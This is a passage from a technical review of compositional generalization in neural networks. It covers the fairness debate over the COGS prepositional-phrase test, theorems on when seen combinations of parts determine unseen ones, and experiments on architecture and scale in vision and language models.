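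Here the training data contained the necessary information, so the failures suggest a limitation in the networks. Geiger and colleagues attribute them to the architecture. Three of the four standard networks compress each sentence separately before comparing the two, and the fourth can match words but can't repeat the matching at each level up a tree. Larger networks made the same errors. When the researchers withheld the intermediate results, every network failed, but the task was then no longer fair by their definition. Li's digits are a similar case, since each step receives only familiar inputs but the network is never given the intermediate result.

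### Prepositional phrases in subjects

The dispute over fairness has centred on one test in COGS, the data set of English sentences and logical formulas. *COGS* (2020) reports near-perfect scores on ordinary test sentences and poor scores on new combinations, especially in tests of *structural generalization*. In these, a type of phrase appears in a new position. In *lexical generalization*, only a word does. The disputed test moves prepositional phrases from objects to subjects, and its training data have the same shape as the table of 0s and 1s:

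| | In an object | In a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simple noun phrase | "ate the cake" | "The cake burned" |
| With a prepositional phrase | "ate the cake on the table" | held out |

A learner could fill the last cell by interpreting "the cake on the table" the same way wherever it occurs, or by concluding that such phrases belong only in objects. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, call the second inference quite reasonable, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for example in case marking. They tentatively suggest that the test isn't strictly fair.

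Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, go further and argue that it is not well posed. Their example is the adjective "asleep". Most English adjectives can follow "is" or come before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". "The cat is asleep" is fine, but "the asleep cat" is not. A learner who has seen an adjective only after "is" therefore can't know whether it can come before a noun.

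Jabbar and colleagues begin with a lexical test that networks usually pass. The name "Paula" appears in training only as a single word with its logical form, and the test puts it into sentences. A small Transformer got 92% right with Paula as subject. When the researchers gave Paula a verb-like logical form, accuracy fell to 3%. When they instead kept the usual form but removed every name from subject position in training, accuracy fell to 22%. They infer that the network succeeds by recognizing Paula as a name and treating it like the other names, which it has seen in every position. Prepositional phrases, by contrast, never appear in subject position in training.

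The researchers then added subjects containing "beside" to the training data, while "in" and "on" still occurred only in objects. Accuracy on the disputed test rose from 4% to 87%.

T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary English, reached 76% after fine-tuning on ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues' revised version of COGS, while networks trained from scratch scored close to zero. T5 had surely seen prepositional phrases in subjects during pretraining, but it predates COGS, so it can't have learned the dataset's logical formulas then. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that pretraining resolves the ambiguity without exposing the model to the task itself.

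On the original COGS, however, T5 scored 0% on the same test, according to results that Wu and colleagues collected. Familiarity with English did not help until the format of the formulas changed, so ambiguity about where the phrases can occur is not the only obstacle.

### Whether a fair test must settle the answer

Moisio and colleagues disagree that the test is ill-posed. Geiger and colleagues formally define a property that is *sufficient* for fairness, but they also mention a minimal requirement, which suggests that the property is necessary. Moisio and colleagues accept that it is sufficient but consider it too strict as a necessary condition, because nobody could then ever expect structural generalization from a model. In their view, the experiments with Paula and "beside" show only that these particular structural tests are harder than these lexical ones.

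Their own experiments support them on this point, since training on more varied noun phrases raised accuracy on this test to 92%. The lookup-table learner would still have had no entry for a prepositional phrase in a subject, so passing the test doesn't require a training set that meets the condition. Prepositional phrases could still have been an exception, so the richer data didn't strictly settle the answer, but they did make the intended answer much easier for the network to find.

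Moisio and colleagues also appeal to human readers. Their example is a sentence with a subject of more than thirty words, about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and went to sleep in its burrow. Most readers have probably never seen a subject with exactly that structure, but they understand it. The example shows that people can handle new structures. But its readers already know English, so it doesn't show how well people would do with as little evidence as COGS provides.

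Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, tried to recreate the thin evidence. They taught English-speaking adults an invented language of eight words, using short videos in which one shape hits another. Its only adjective, meaning "blue", modified only grammatical objects in training. The participants then described scenes in which the subject was blue. Of the 68 participants, 26 had learned the language, and 88% of their answers put the adjective on the subject as intended.

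These participants might have been copying English, which allows "the blue star" anywhere. In a second experiment, the adjective meant that a shape cracked because of the collision. English can express a result like this for an object, as in "wiped the table clean", but not in the same way for a subject. The share of intended answers fell to 68%. Of the 55 successful learners, just under half extended the adjective to subjects every time, and seven never did.

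Kim and Smolensky reach the opposite conclusion to Jabbar and colleagues, arguing that such a test is meant to have ambiguous training data. When two rules fit the data, the learner's choice reveals its *inductive bias*, meaning its preference among rules that fit equally well. Since people tend to choose the broader rule, a model meant to generalize like people should too.

Jabbar and colleagues object that adults come to the experiment with a language and practice at spotting patterns, whereas a network trained from scratch has neither. They also doubt that the second experiment excluded help from English, because participants may simply have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle". The experiments were also limited to an adjective. Kim and Smolensky had tried prepositional phrases in pilots, but only 10% of participants learned the language.

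The human results don't show that the training data determine the answer. The seven participants who kept the adjective on objects had learned the training sentences as well as the others, and the rule they chose fits those sentences. Jabbar and colleagues are right on that point. But the results do give a reason to prefer one answer to the other, which is all Kim and Smolensky need if the goal is to compare models with people.

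### Moving the phrases and adding new ones

Wu and colleagues suspected that COGS favored the narrow rule more than it had to. Its formulas identify each noun by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. In "Emma ate the cake on the table", the cake is number 3 and the table number 6. In "The cake on the table burned", they are 1 and 4. The numbers attached to prepositional phrases are therefore always fairly high in training, for reasons unrelated to meaning. The test also requires the formula for the phrase to come earlier than it ever does in training, and the network never put it there in its answers.

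They loosened these associations without putting a prepositional phrase in any subject. In 5% of the training sentences with a prepositional phrase, they moved the object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent". The box now has a low position number, but it is still the thing lent. Moving these objects raised a Transformer's accuracy from 0% to 18.6%. Scattering the filler word "um" through some sentences, which shifts the numbering without changing the meaning, brought it to 20.5%. Position clearly mattered, but the model still got about four in five answers wrong.

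Their other change was to add participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship", and Moisio and colleagues later re-examined this change. In the original experiment, accuracy was 24.7% when these phrases had their own label in the formulas and 82.7% when they shared the label of prepositional phrases.

Because the shared label makes "painting" in effect another preposition, it turns the structural test into a lexical one, as Moisio and colleagues point out. The training data then look like this:

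| Linking word | In an object | In a subject |
|---|---|---|
| "painting" and other participles | in training | in training |
| "in", "on", "beside" | in training | held out |

Before the change, the right-hand column was empty. Now the network only has to use "on" where "painting" appeared in training, much as it has to use "Paula" where other names appeared. Jabbar and colleagues fill the column more directly by adding "beside", and the resulting accuracy is similar.

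The 82.7% is good evidence that the network can apply a familiar structure to another word, but poor evidence that it can move a structure to a new position. The separate label preserves that second challenge, but word positions alone don't explain the 24.7%, because accuracy fell back almost to zero when Moisio and colleagues kept the new phrases in subjects and removed them from objects.

### What a failure reveals

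A network that answers 2 in the fourth cell of the opening table passes if the designer had addition in mind and fails if the designer had exclusive-or in mind, although its training and weights are the same in both cases. The failure shows that the network generalized differently than the designer intended, but it doesn't show that the network can't compute exclusive-or.

The same distinction applies to COGS. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) uses a programming language designed to mirror a Transformer's operations, and argues that the architecture should be capable of the structural tests. On that view, a score of 0% reflects what the network learned rather than what it could represent. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reports that models that build an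 explicit tree learn structural generalization in COGS quite easily. Their design favors the intended rule, so they need less evidence to learn it. If a researcher wants a model that favors such rules, an ordinary Transformer's failure on the same data does reveal a weakness.

A researcher can find out what the data lacked by keeping the network fixed and changing the training set. In the experiment with "beside", adding a few more kinds of sentence was enough, so the network had been missing evidence about subjects. This conclusion holds only for that network. When Wu and colleagues added participial phrases with their own label, a recurrent network averaged 54.9% on the disputed test, more than twice the Transformer's score.

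Some failures have little to do with combination. COGS also tests clauses nested more deeply than any in training. These sentences are longer, so their formulas need position numbers that never appeared in training, and the test contains new parts as well as new combinations. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences end to end, which supplied the higher numbers without deeper nesting. Accuracy on the deeper clauses then rose well above the best published results. Deleting the redundant "x" and underscore before each number also helped, although it left the meaning of every formula unchanged. It raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on a test that puts a name that appeared in training only as a single word into object position.

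Jabbar and colleagues recommend that test designers work out in advance how a learner could infer the intended answer from the training data, and publish that reasoning. They consider a test ill-posed if no such reasoning exists, or if different lines of reasoning lead to different answers. Kim and Smolensky would still use such a test, provided that people had taken it first.

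## Conditions under which seen combinations determine unseen ones

Some assumptions about how parts combine leave only one possible answer for a missing combination. Suppose a camera measures the brightness of two surfaces under two lamps, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Surface 2 | 0.7 | held out |

If brightness is a contribution from the surface plus a contribution from the lamp, the missing value is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. If it is the surface's reflectivity multiplied by the lamp's strength, lamp 2 must be 1.4 times as strong as lamp 1, and the missing value is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. Each rule gives a definite answer, although the three measurements fit both.

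A guarantee that a model will generalize to new combinations requires assumptions both about which combinations the training data covers and about the function that joins the parts.

### When the joining rule is known

Wiedemer and colleagues assume that the joining rule is known and only the parts have to be learned. They write the true function as

$$f(z) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K))$$

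In the two-sprite drawing task, z₁ lists the position, shape, size and colour of one sprite, and φ₁ draws that sprite on a separate canvas. The second sprite has its own list and canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. The model must use the same C and the same division into slots, but it can learn any smooth drawing functions.

The proof is easiest to follow when C is addition, so that f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂). A small change in z₁ then affects the output only through φ₁:

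$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1}(z_1, z_2) = \varphi_1'(z_1)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on z₂. If training contains every value of z₁ with at least one value of z₂, the training data determines the derivative of φ₁ everywhere, and the same goes for φ₂. Integrating the derivatives from a known starting point gives the function. For example, let f(0, 0) = 1, and suppose the derivative in the training data is 2z₁ in the first direction and 3 in the second. Then f(2, 5) = 1 + 4 + 15 = 20, even if no training example pairs 2 with 5.

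The first coverage assumption is compositional support, which means that each slot takes the same set of values in training and testing. The training inputs must also fill at least a thin band around each point, because a derivative is defined by comparing nearby points.

Overlapping sprites require a further condition. When the front sprite hides a pixel of the back one, changing that pixel doesn't change the picture, so the pixel can't be inferred from that picture. The training set must therefore include the same back sprite with the front sprite in enough different places that every pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once. Wiedemer and colleagues call this condition *sufficient support*. Formally, for each value of a slot there must be a finite set of training points with that value for which the summed derivative of C with respect to the slot's canvas has full rank.

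Under these conditions, plus some technical ones, a model that matches f exactly on the training support also matches it on every test combination.

To test this, Wiedemer and colleagues compared two networks of about the same size. The compositional one drew each sprite separately and had the overlay rule built in, while the monolithic one drew the whole picture at once. Both received the sprites' true properties as input. In the restricted training set, one sprite varied freely while the other stayed in a fixed setting (one of two settings when it was the front sprite). They scored each network by R², the share of the variation in the pictures that it reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect network, 0 for one that always draws the average picture, and negative for anything worse than that.

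| Training set | Network | R² on training combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all combinations | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random sample of all combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Restricted | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Restricted | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The monolithic network can draw the whole range of pictures, as the first row shows, so its failure on the restricted set isn't due to a lack of capacity. The failure also couldn't have been predicted from its in-distribution score. On the restricted set, its mean squared error was about 48 times as large over all combinations as on the training ones, whereas the compositional network's was 1.8 times as large. The theorem doesn't bound that second ratio, because it covers only a perfect fit. Wiedemer and colleagues leave bounds for imperfect models to future work.

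They also deliberately broke the coverage conditions. When one range of horizontal positions was missing for a sprite, R² over all combinations fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated in the missing range. When the two sprites' properties were always so similar that parts of the back sprite were never visible, R² averaged 0.589 and varied widely between runs.

A third variation gave each canvas a transparency value for every pixel. No training set can then meet the sufficient-support condition, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel never affects the picture. Yet the network with this change had the best score, 0.979. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for generalization.

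Knowing the joining rule C is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, but Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language the rule has to be learned.

### Completing a table of products

The multiplication rule for surfaces and lamps is the simplest *bilinear* model. A bilinear model represents each part as a list of numbers and combines two parts by multiplying the matching entries of their lists and adding the products. When each list has only one number, the table has *rank one*, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. If a two-by-two table has a and b in the top row and c in the bottom left, the missing entry is bc/a.

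Longer lists allow more complicated tables. Suppose brightness is the sum of a red and a green channel, so each surface and each lamp has two numbers. In training, a red surface has brightness 1 under a red lamp and 0 under a green one, and a green surface has brightness 0 under the red lamp. The green surface under the green lamp could then have any brightness. Three seen entries were enough for the rank-one table but aren't enough here, because the green channel contributes nothing to any of them.

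Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, treat the problem as one of *matrix completion*, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. Both they and Netanyahu and colleagues assume that training covers three blocks of a larger table and that only the fourth may be missing. In the version by Netanyahu and colleagues, P₁ and P₂ are distributions over the first part, and Q₁ and Q₂ are distributions over the second. There must be a number κ such that, for every set of inputs,

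$$P_1Q_1 + P_1Q_2 + P_2Q_1 \le \kappa\,p, \qquad q \le \kappa\,(P_1Q_1 + P_1Q_2 + P_2Q_1 + P_2Q_2)$$

where p and q are again the training and test distributions. The fourth block, P₂Q₂, appears only on the test side. The density ratio q/p can therefore be infinite while κ stays finite.

The function must meet three conditions. It must be bilinear with lists of a fixed length r, its outputs must lie between −M and M, and all r dimensions must matter in the top-left block. The last condition is measured by σ², a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of each part's list with itself. In the example with coloured light, σ² is zero because green light is missing from the top-left cell.

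If the model is bilinear too, the loss is squared error and the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ), then

$$R_q(f) \le \kappa^2\left(1 + \frac{64M^4}{\sigma^4}\right) R_p(f)$$

In the original lamp table, M can be 1. The top-left entry is 0.5, which splits into √0.5 for the surface and √0.5 for the lamp, so σ² = 0.5. If the three seen cells are equally common and the test contains only the fourth, κ is 3. The factor is then 9 × 257 = 2,313, and the bound applies as long as the training risk is below about 0.042. (With κ = 2 the formula would give 1,028, but κ can't be below 3, because the three distributions on the left of the coverage condition have a total probability of 3, while p has a total of 1.)

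If the model is off by 0.01 in each seen cell, the training risk is 0.0001, and the bound's factor of 2,313 allows a test risk of 0.23, or an error of about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error is much smaller. With 0.49 in the top left and 0.71 in the other two seen cells, the model predicts 0.71²/0.49 = 1.03 for the missing cell instead of 0.98, so its squared error there is about 24 times the training risk.

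The prediction error does depend on σ, though, because dividing by a small top-left entry magnifies errors in the seen entries. If the top-left entry is 0.05 and the other two seen entries are both 0.2, the missing one is 0.2²/0.05 = 0.8. Errors of 0.01 in the seen entries can change the prediction to 0.21²/0.04 = 1.10, which is off by 0.30.

The form of the bound matters more than its size. Bounds based on the distance between distributions add an amount that stays the same however well the model fits, whereas this bound multiplies the training risk. Subtracting R_p from both sides shows that the shift part of the usual split is at most 2,312 times the in-distribution part, so a model with no training risk has no shift part either. More examples of the seen combinations can therefore help with the unseen one by reducing the training risk. They could not help a learner choose between the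 earlier models f and g, whose training risk was already zero.

Real tables rarely have an exact rank. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that in typical data the dimensions get weaker without a sharp cutoff. A model with r dimensions leaves out the weaker ones. Increasing r leaves out less but amplifies estimation errors, by factors such as r⁴ in their bound. They assume that the strength of the i-th dimension falls like i^−(1+γ). For ordinary training, their error bound shrinks to zero as the data grow if γ is greater than 3 and the learned lists are well-conditioned, which roughly means that none of the model's r dimensions is too weak. A two-stage training procedure works for any positive γ and doesn't require the lists to be well-conditioned.

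### Recognizing a combination from its relatives

Drawing a blue triangle starts from its parts, but recognizing one starts from the picture. For this problem, Mahajan and colleagues make an assumption about how likely each picture is, given its attributes:

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} E_i(x, z_i)\Big)$$

E_i is an *energy*, which is low when picture x fits the value z_i of attribute i, and Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each energy can be a complicated function of the whole picture, but it can depend on only one attribute.

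Because the energies add, those of a blue triangle follow from three other kinds of picture:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{blue triangle}) = \log p(x \mid \text{blue circle}) + \log p(x \mid \text{red triangle}) - \log p(x \mid \text{red circle}) + \text{constant}$$

The terms for red and circle cancel, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 then determines the constant. The calculation is the same as 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 in the lamp table, but with log-probabilities.

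The *discrete affine hull* of a training set contains every combination that can be built by adding and subtracting seen combinations with weights that sum to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model has this additive form and matches the true distribution on the seen combinations, it also matches the true distribution on every combination in the hull. They also show that generalization beyond the hull is impossible under their assumptions.

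With two attributes, we can find the hull by drawing a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line between a colour and a shape whenever training contains that pair. An unseen pair lies in the hull if a path of lines connects its colour to its shape.

| Kinds of picture in training | Unseen kinds in the hull |
|---|---|
| All except blue triangles | 1 of 1 |
| The six kinds off the diagonal | 3 of 3 |
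| Red circles, squares and triangles, plus green and blue circles | 4 of 4 |
| Red and green circles and squares, plus blue triangles | 0 of 4 |
| Red circles, green squares and blue triangles | 0 of 6 |

All five training sets contain every colour and every shape. Two of them have five kinds of picture each. One of these determines the whole grid, but the other determines no unseen combinations because blue and triangle occur only with each other in it. So even under a strong assumption about the function, a training set that contains every part may not determine the unseen combinations.

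The number of combinations needed grows much more slowly than the total number of combinations. For m attributes with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues show that if d is large enough, 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations put all dᵐ possible combinations in the hull with probability above 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with 100 values each and a 90% probability, the formula gives about 19,200 combinations out of 10 billion.

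Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) trains a classifier with one energy per attribute value and a separate correction, or *bias*, for each seen combination. It then replaces the combinations' training frequencies with their expected test frequencies, which by default are the same for every combination. Training sets no bias for unseen combinations, so CRM calculates one for each from the learned energies and the training pictures.

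The researchers took standard image data sets (Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift) and text data sets (MultiNLI and CivilComments) in which every combination, or "group", occurs in training, and removed one group at a time. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, then averaged the results over the removed groups.

| Data set | Ordinary training, one group removed | CRM, one group removed | CRM, all groups present |
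|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is the accuracy lost because a group was missing, which ranges from 1.3 points on MetaShift to 16 on MultiNLI. If the energies were exactly additive and the model fit perfectly, there would be no loss.

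Ordinary training is a weak baseline. CRM beat the best of the other methods that use group labels by 14 points on CelebA but by less than 4 on MultiNLI. On a sixth data set, NICO++, its lead was 3.6 points, less than the reported uncertainty. With five attributes on CelebA instead of two, the lead grew to 28.9 points. Without the calculated bias, CRM's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds, and by 9 to 28 points on the other data sets.

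### A condition on every step

Li offers a necessary and sufficient condition for provable compositional generalization, with a proof checked by computer. The true function can be any network of deterministic steps, with or without addition or multiplication, as long as each step receives no input in testing that it didn't receive in training.

In Li's three-digit task, the correct program first computes z, the exclusive-or of the first two digits, and then combines z with the third. A network that follows this program must produce some internal code for z, although the training data never state its value. The condition has three parts:

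- The network's steps have the same layout as the true program.
- On the training data, two different values of z never share a code.
- Each value of z has only one code.

The held-out input 100 shows why the last requirement matters. The beginnings 01 and 10 both give z = 1. If the network uses a different code for each, the second step receives the code for 10 only with a final 1 during training, because 101 is the only training input that begins with 10. The input 100 then combines that code with a final 0, a pair that was not in training. If both beginnings share a code, the training input 010 has already paired that code with a final 0. This explains why Li's network succeeded only with added noise and a penalty that removed redundant information.

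Li also tested the requirement that different values have different codes by removing 001 and 011 from training. In the four remaining inputs, the first digit always equals the third. A network can then get every training input right using the second digit as its code, even though the same code stands for z = 0 in 000 and z = 1 in 101. Test accuracy was zero.

The proof that the condition is sufficient works upward from the inputs. If a step in a test case receives the same true values as in some training case, it also receives the same codes, because the codes are one-to-one. The step is deterministic, so it produces the same result as in training. Repeating this argument for each step gives the correct final output.

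The claim that the condition is *necessary* is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that a model can provably generalize only if each of its steps has received all its test inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". Without that clause, the lamp table would be a counterexample. The multiplication step never receives surface 2 together with lamp 2 in training, yet the missing entry is determined because the rule is fixed in advance. Li counts built-in rules such as linear models among the equivalents. Li also notes that a network could be correct by luck, so the condition is necessary only for a guarantee of generalization.

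Using the theorem also requires knowing the layout of the true program. Li considers this unavoidable and suggests that designers take this structure from fields like linguistics and biology.

### Built-in structure in vision models

The theorems suggest that networks with the right structure should do better on new combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* tests this in vision models, using a new way to divide each data set into training and test pictures. It controls how far a test picture is from training by setting the minimum number of relevant attributes that the picture shares with its nearest training picture. If size, shape and colour all matter, a test picture of a small blue cube shares two attributes with its nearest training picture when training includes small blue balls and large blue cubes but no small blue cubes. In a harder test,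 training would have no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue objects, so the nearest training picture would share only one attribute.

On two of the six data sets, Shapes3D and dSprites, most models were nearly perfect when at least two attributes had to match but struggled when only one had to. A network that has merged shape and size into a single feature can pass the easier test as long as training contains that pair of shape and size. The harder test requires it to separate the two attributes.

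The researchers then compared ordinary networks with ones that treat the attributes separately. A separate network for each attribute beat the best standard architecture by an average of 21.38%, but needed several times as many parameters. To use fewer parameters, they developed Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer and output layer for each attribute and share everything in between. This increased the number of parameters by only 6.4 to 16%. The table gives the percentage of unseen combinations on which a model got every attribute right, for four of the data sets.

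| Data set | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Structure helps, but even completely separate networks fail on between a quarter and a half of the new combinations, probably because separation is a weaker property than the one the theorems assume. A network that only has to name the shape still receives the colour as part of the image. If some colours never occur with some shapes in training, colour is a useful clue to shape, and nothing in the architecture prevents the network from using it. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not change the overall pattern.

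### More pictures, more pairs or larger networks

These gains came from architecture, but most progress in machine learning has come from scale. "Scale" can mean more examples of the same combinations, more combinations, or a larger network, and each affects performance on unseen combinations differently.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the first two. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. In the basic setting, each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, which left out a diagonal of the grid. The networks were nearly perfect on the six seen combinations, but on some tasks they lost most of that accuracy on the three unseen ones. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy dropped by around 78%. Under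 an additive rule the six combinations determine the other three, so these networks lacked structure.

In another experiment, each value occurred in only one combination. The researchers quadrupled the number of pictures, but accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones. They correctly conclude that more data of the same kind isn't enough, but this setting couldn't have produced any other result. If training contains only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, a network can't tell whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. No unseen combination lies in the affine hull of the training combinations, so even a perfect learner couldn't determine the unseen ones from this data.

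Adding new combinations did help. When training covered more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% in most of the data sets. The networks' internal features were also nearly additive, so the features of a blue triangle were close to a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "triangle". At lower coverage, colour and shape could often be read from the features, but the features were less additive.

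Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are perfectly additive and their vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets every other combination right. In larger grids, those combinations must also link up, or they could form separate groups like the blue triangles above. Under these conditions, the six cells that were too few for ResNet-50 would be enough. Uselis and colleagues also tested older pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every data set, but none was perfect overall, so pretraining seems to supply only part of the necessary structure.

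**Larger networks.** Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give the strongest case that scale can replace built-in structure. Each of their tasks is a small artificial network, built by selecting up to K modules from a set of M and adding their weights. Each module is a table of weights. A plain fully connected network, with nothing in its architecture that reflects the modules, receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce the same output as the task network.

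With enough training tasks and enough neurons, this network generalized to tasks it had never seen. When each task combined three of 16 modules, R² on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing the task, including written instructions and worked examples. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

A larger network can also memorize more, so it isn't obvious that size should help. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a fully connected network can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorizing every task would take exponentially many. They suggest that training tends to find the simpler solution, but they don't prove it.

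Scale did not make up for poor coverage. Generalization suffered when a module never occurred in training or when a group of modules occurred only with each other. Redhardt and colleagues prove that in the second case several different task families produce identical training data, so the data cannot determine which family is correct, whatever the network's size. The same problem arises with blue triangles when blue and triangle occur only together. Generalization also dropped noticeably when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. The paper's October title is more accurate than its July 2025 title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

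*COGITAO* tested the suggestion on visual puzzles by increasing the size of two Transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Performance on unseen compositions did not improve significantly. But the training set stayed at 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues claim a benefit from size only when there is enough data. An older study, *-CFQ* (2020), extended the CFQ questions to larger training sets and found that compositional tests stayed difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping.

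Scaling up the number of training combinations increases coverage, and with enough coverage an ordinary network can also learn the structure. Redhardt and colleagues found direct signs of this. In networks that generalized well, a linear calculation on the internal activations could recover which modules a task used. In networks that failed, it often couldn't, even when the task description listed the modules, so the network had lost that information. In four image generators, the same kind of measurement accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in how often the model drew different kinds of scene correctly.

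Built-in structure reduces the training coverage a network needs. The compositional sprite network succeeded with a training set on which the monolithic one failed completely, and Redhardt and colleagues found that Transformers needed less data than fully connected networks. But neither structure nor scale can determine the answer when several answers are consistent with the training combinations.

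It is hard to check whether the seen combinations in real data determine the unseen ones. Uselis and colleagues counted pairs of adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never occur. Under an additive rule, 199 well-chosen pairs would still be enough to determine a whole table of 100 adjectives and 100 nouns. But such a rule requires "melted" to contribute the same thing to an apple as to cheese, and nobody knows whether it does. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks because the process that generates real data is mostly unknown.

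## What counts as a new combination

The blue triangle is a new combination because the grid describes every picture by its colour and shape. If the nine kinds of picture were instead numbered from 1 to 9, the blue triangle would be a new value of a single part. The pictures and their probabilities are the same under both descriptions.

Wiedemer and colleagues note that any function f trivially fits their compositional scheme if the component functions pass on their inputs unchanged and the joining rule is f itself. Their theorem takes the joining rule as given, so under this description it guarantees only that a model that already has f will get new cases right. The theorem is useful when f can also be described with most of the difficulty in the components and a simple rule for joining them, as with the two sprites.

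*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection to the usual definition of compositionality, under which an expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Any function from constituents to meanings satisfies this definition, even one that gives every idiom an arbitrary meaning.

### From a missing pair to a missing value

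Suppose a rectangle's width and height can each be 1 or 2. Training includes three of the four kinds equally often, and the test contains only the fourth, the 2-by-2 square.

| Width | Height | Area | Width ÷ height | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | in training |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | in training |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | in training |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | held out |

If the parts are width and height, the large square is out-of-combination. If they are area and proportions, its area never occurs in training, so it is out-of-support without being out-of-combination, like the purple pentagon. Both descriptions fully specify a rectangle, because area and proportions together determine width and height. The L1 distance between training and test is 2 under either description, since it depends only on how often each whole rectangle occurs. Atom divergence is calculated from a list of parts, so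 it changes from 0.42 with width and height to 0.71 with area and proportions.

The choice can also determine whether a guarantee applies. If the output is the perimeter, the training rectangles have outputs of 4, 6 and 6. If width and height each add a contribution to the output, the large square must have a perimeter of 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. If area and proportions each add a contribution instead, the training data don't determine the contribution of area 4, so the answer could be any number.

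Netanyahu and colleagues change the description in the other direction when they rewrite an unfamiliar input such as 12 as a starting point, 9, plus a difference, 3. This works only with a suitable starting point. If training covers 1 to 10, starting from 1 gives a difference of 11, which never occurs between two training inputs. Their method therefore selects starting points that leave a difference close to one seen in training.

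### Letting compression choose the parts

Elmoznino and colleagues want the data to determine the parts. Their 2024 definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(Z), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z. Here Z might be a network's internal activations for many pictures. They assume that the shortest program first describes each picture's activations with a short sequence of symbols and then converts the symbols into activations. The symbols, W, are the parts, and the measure of compositionality is

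$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

The score is high when the activations are complicated as a whole but easy to produce from the symbols. A mapping full of idioms gets a lower one because the program has to store each exception.

No algorithm can compute K in general, although compression methods can estimate it. For their tests on real languages, Elmoznino and colleagues used a variant that takes W as given, so the measure again depends on how the parts are chosen.

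Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, apply compression to arbitrary strings and images. They cut an object into pieces and ask how much information must be added to the best models of the pieces to get the best model of the whole. If two halves of a computer program contain the same long block of code, turning it into a reusable function shortens the whole program but would shorten neither half alone. The method can find this shared structure without a prior list of functions, but someone still has to decide where to cut. The results hold only up to small terms that depend partly on the programming language, and for something as small as the table of rectangles, those terms could outweigh any real difference.

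### New sequences that compute old functions

Even when people agree on what the parts are, a new sequence of them may give the same result as an old one. Pruthi and colleagues give an example with three functions on strings: "filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order. Applying filter, mode and sort in that order to "banana" gives "aaa", then "a", then "a". Applying mode, sort and filter also gives "a". On "pepper", the first order gives "e" and the second gives an empty string. The two orders agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel.

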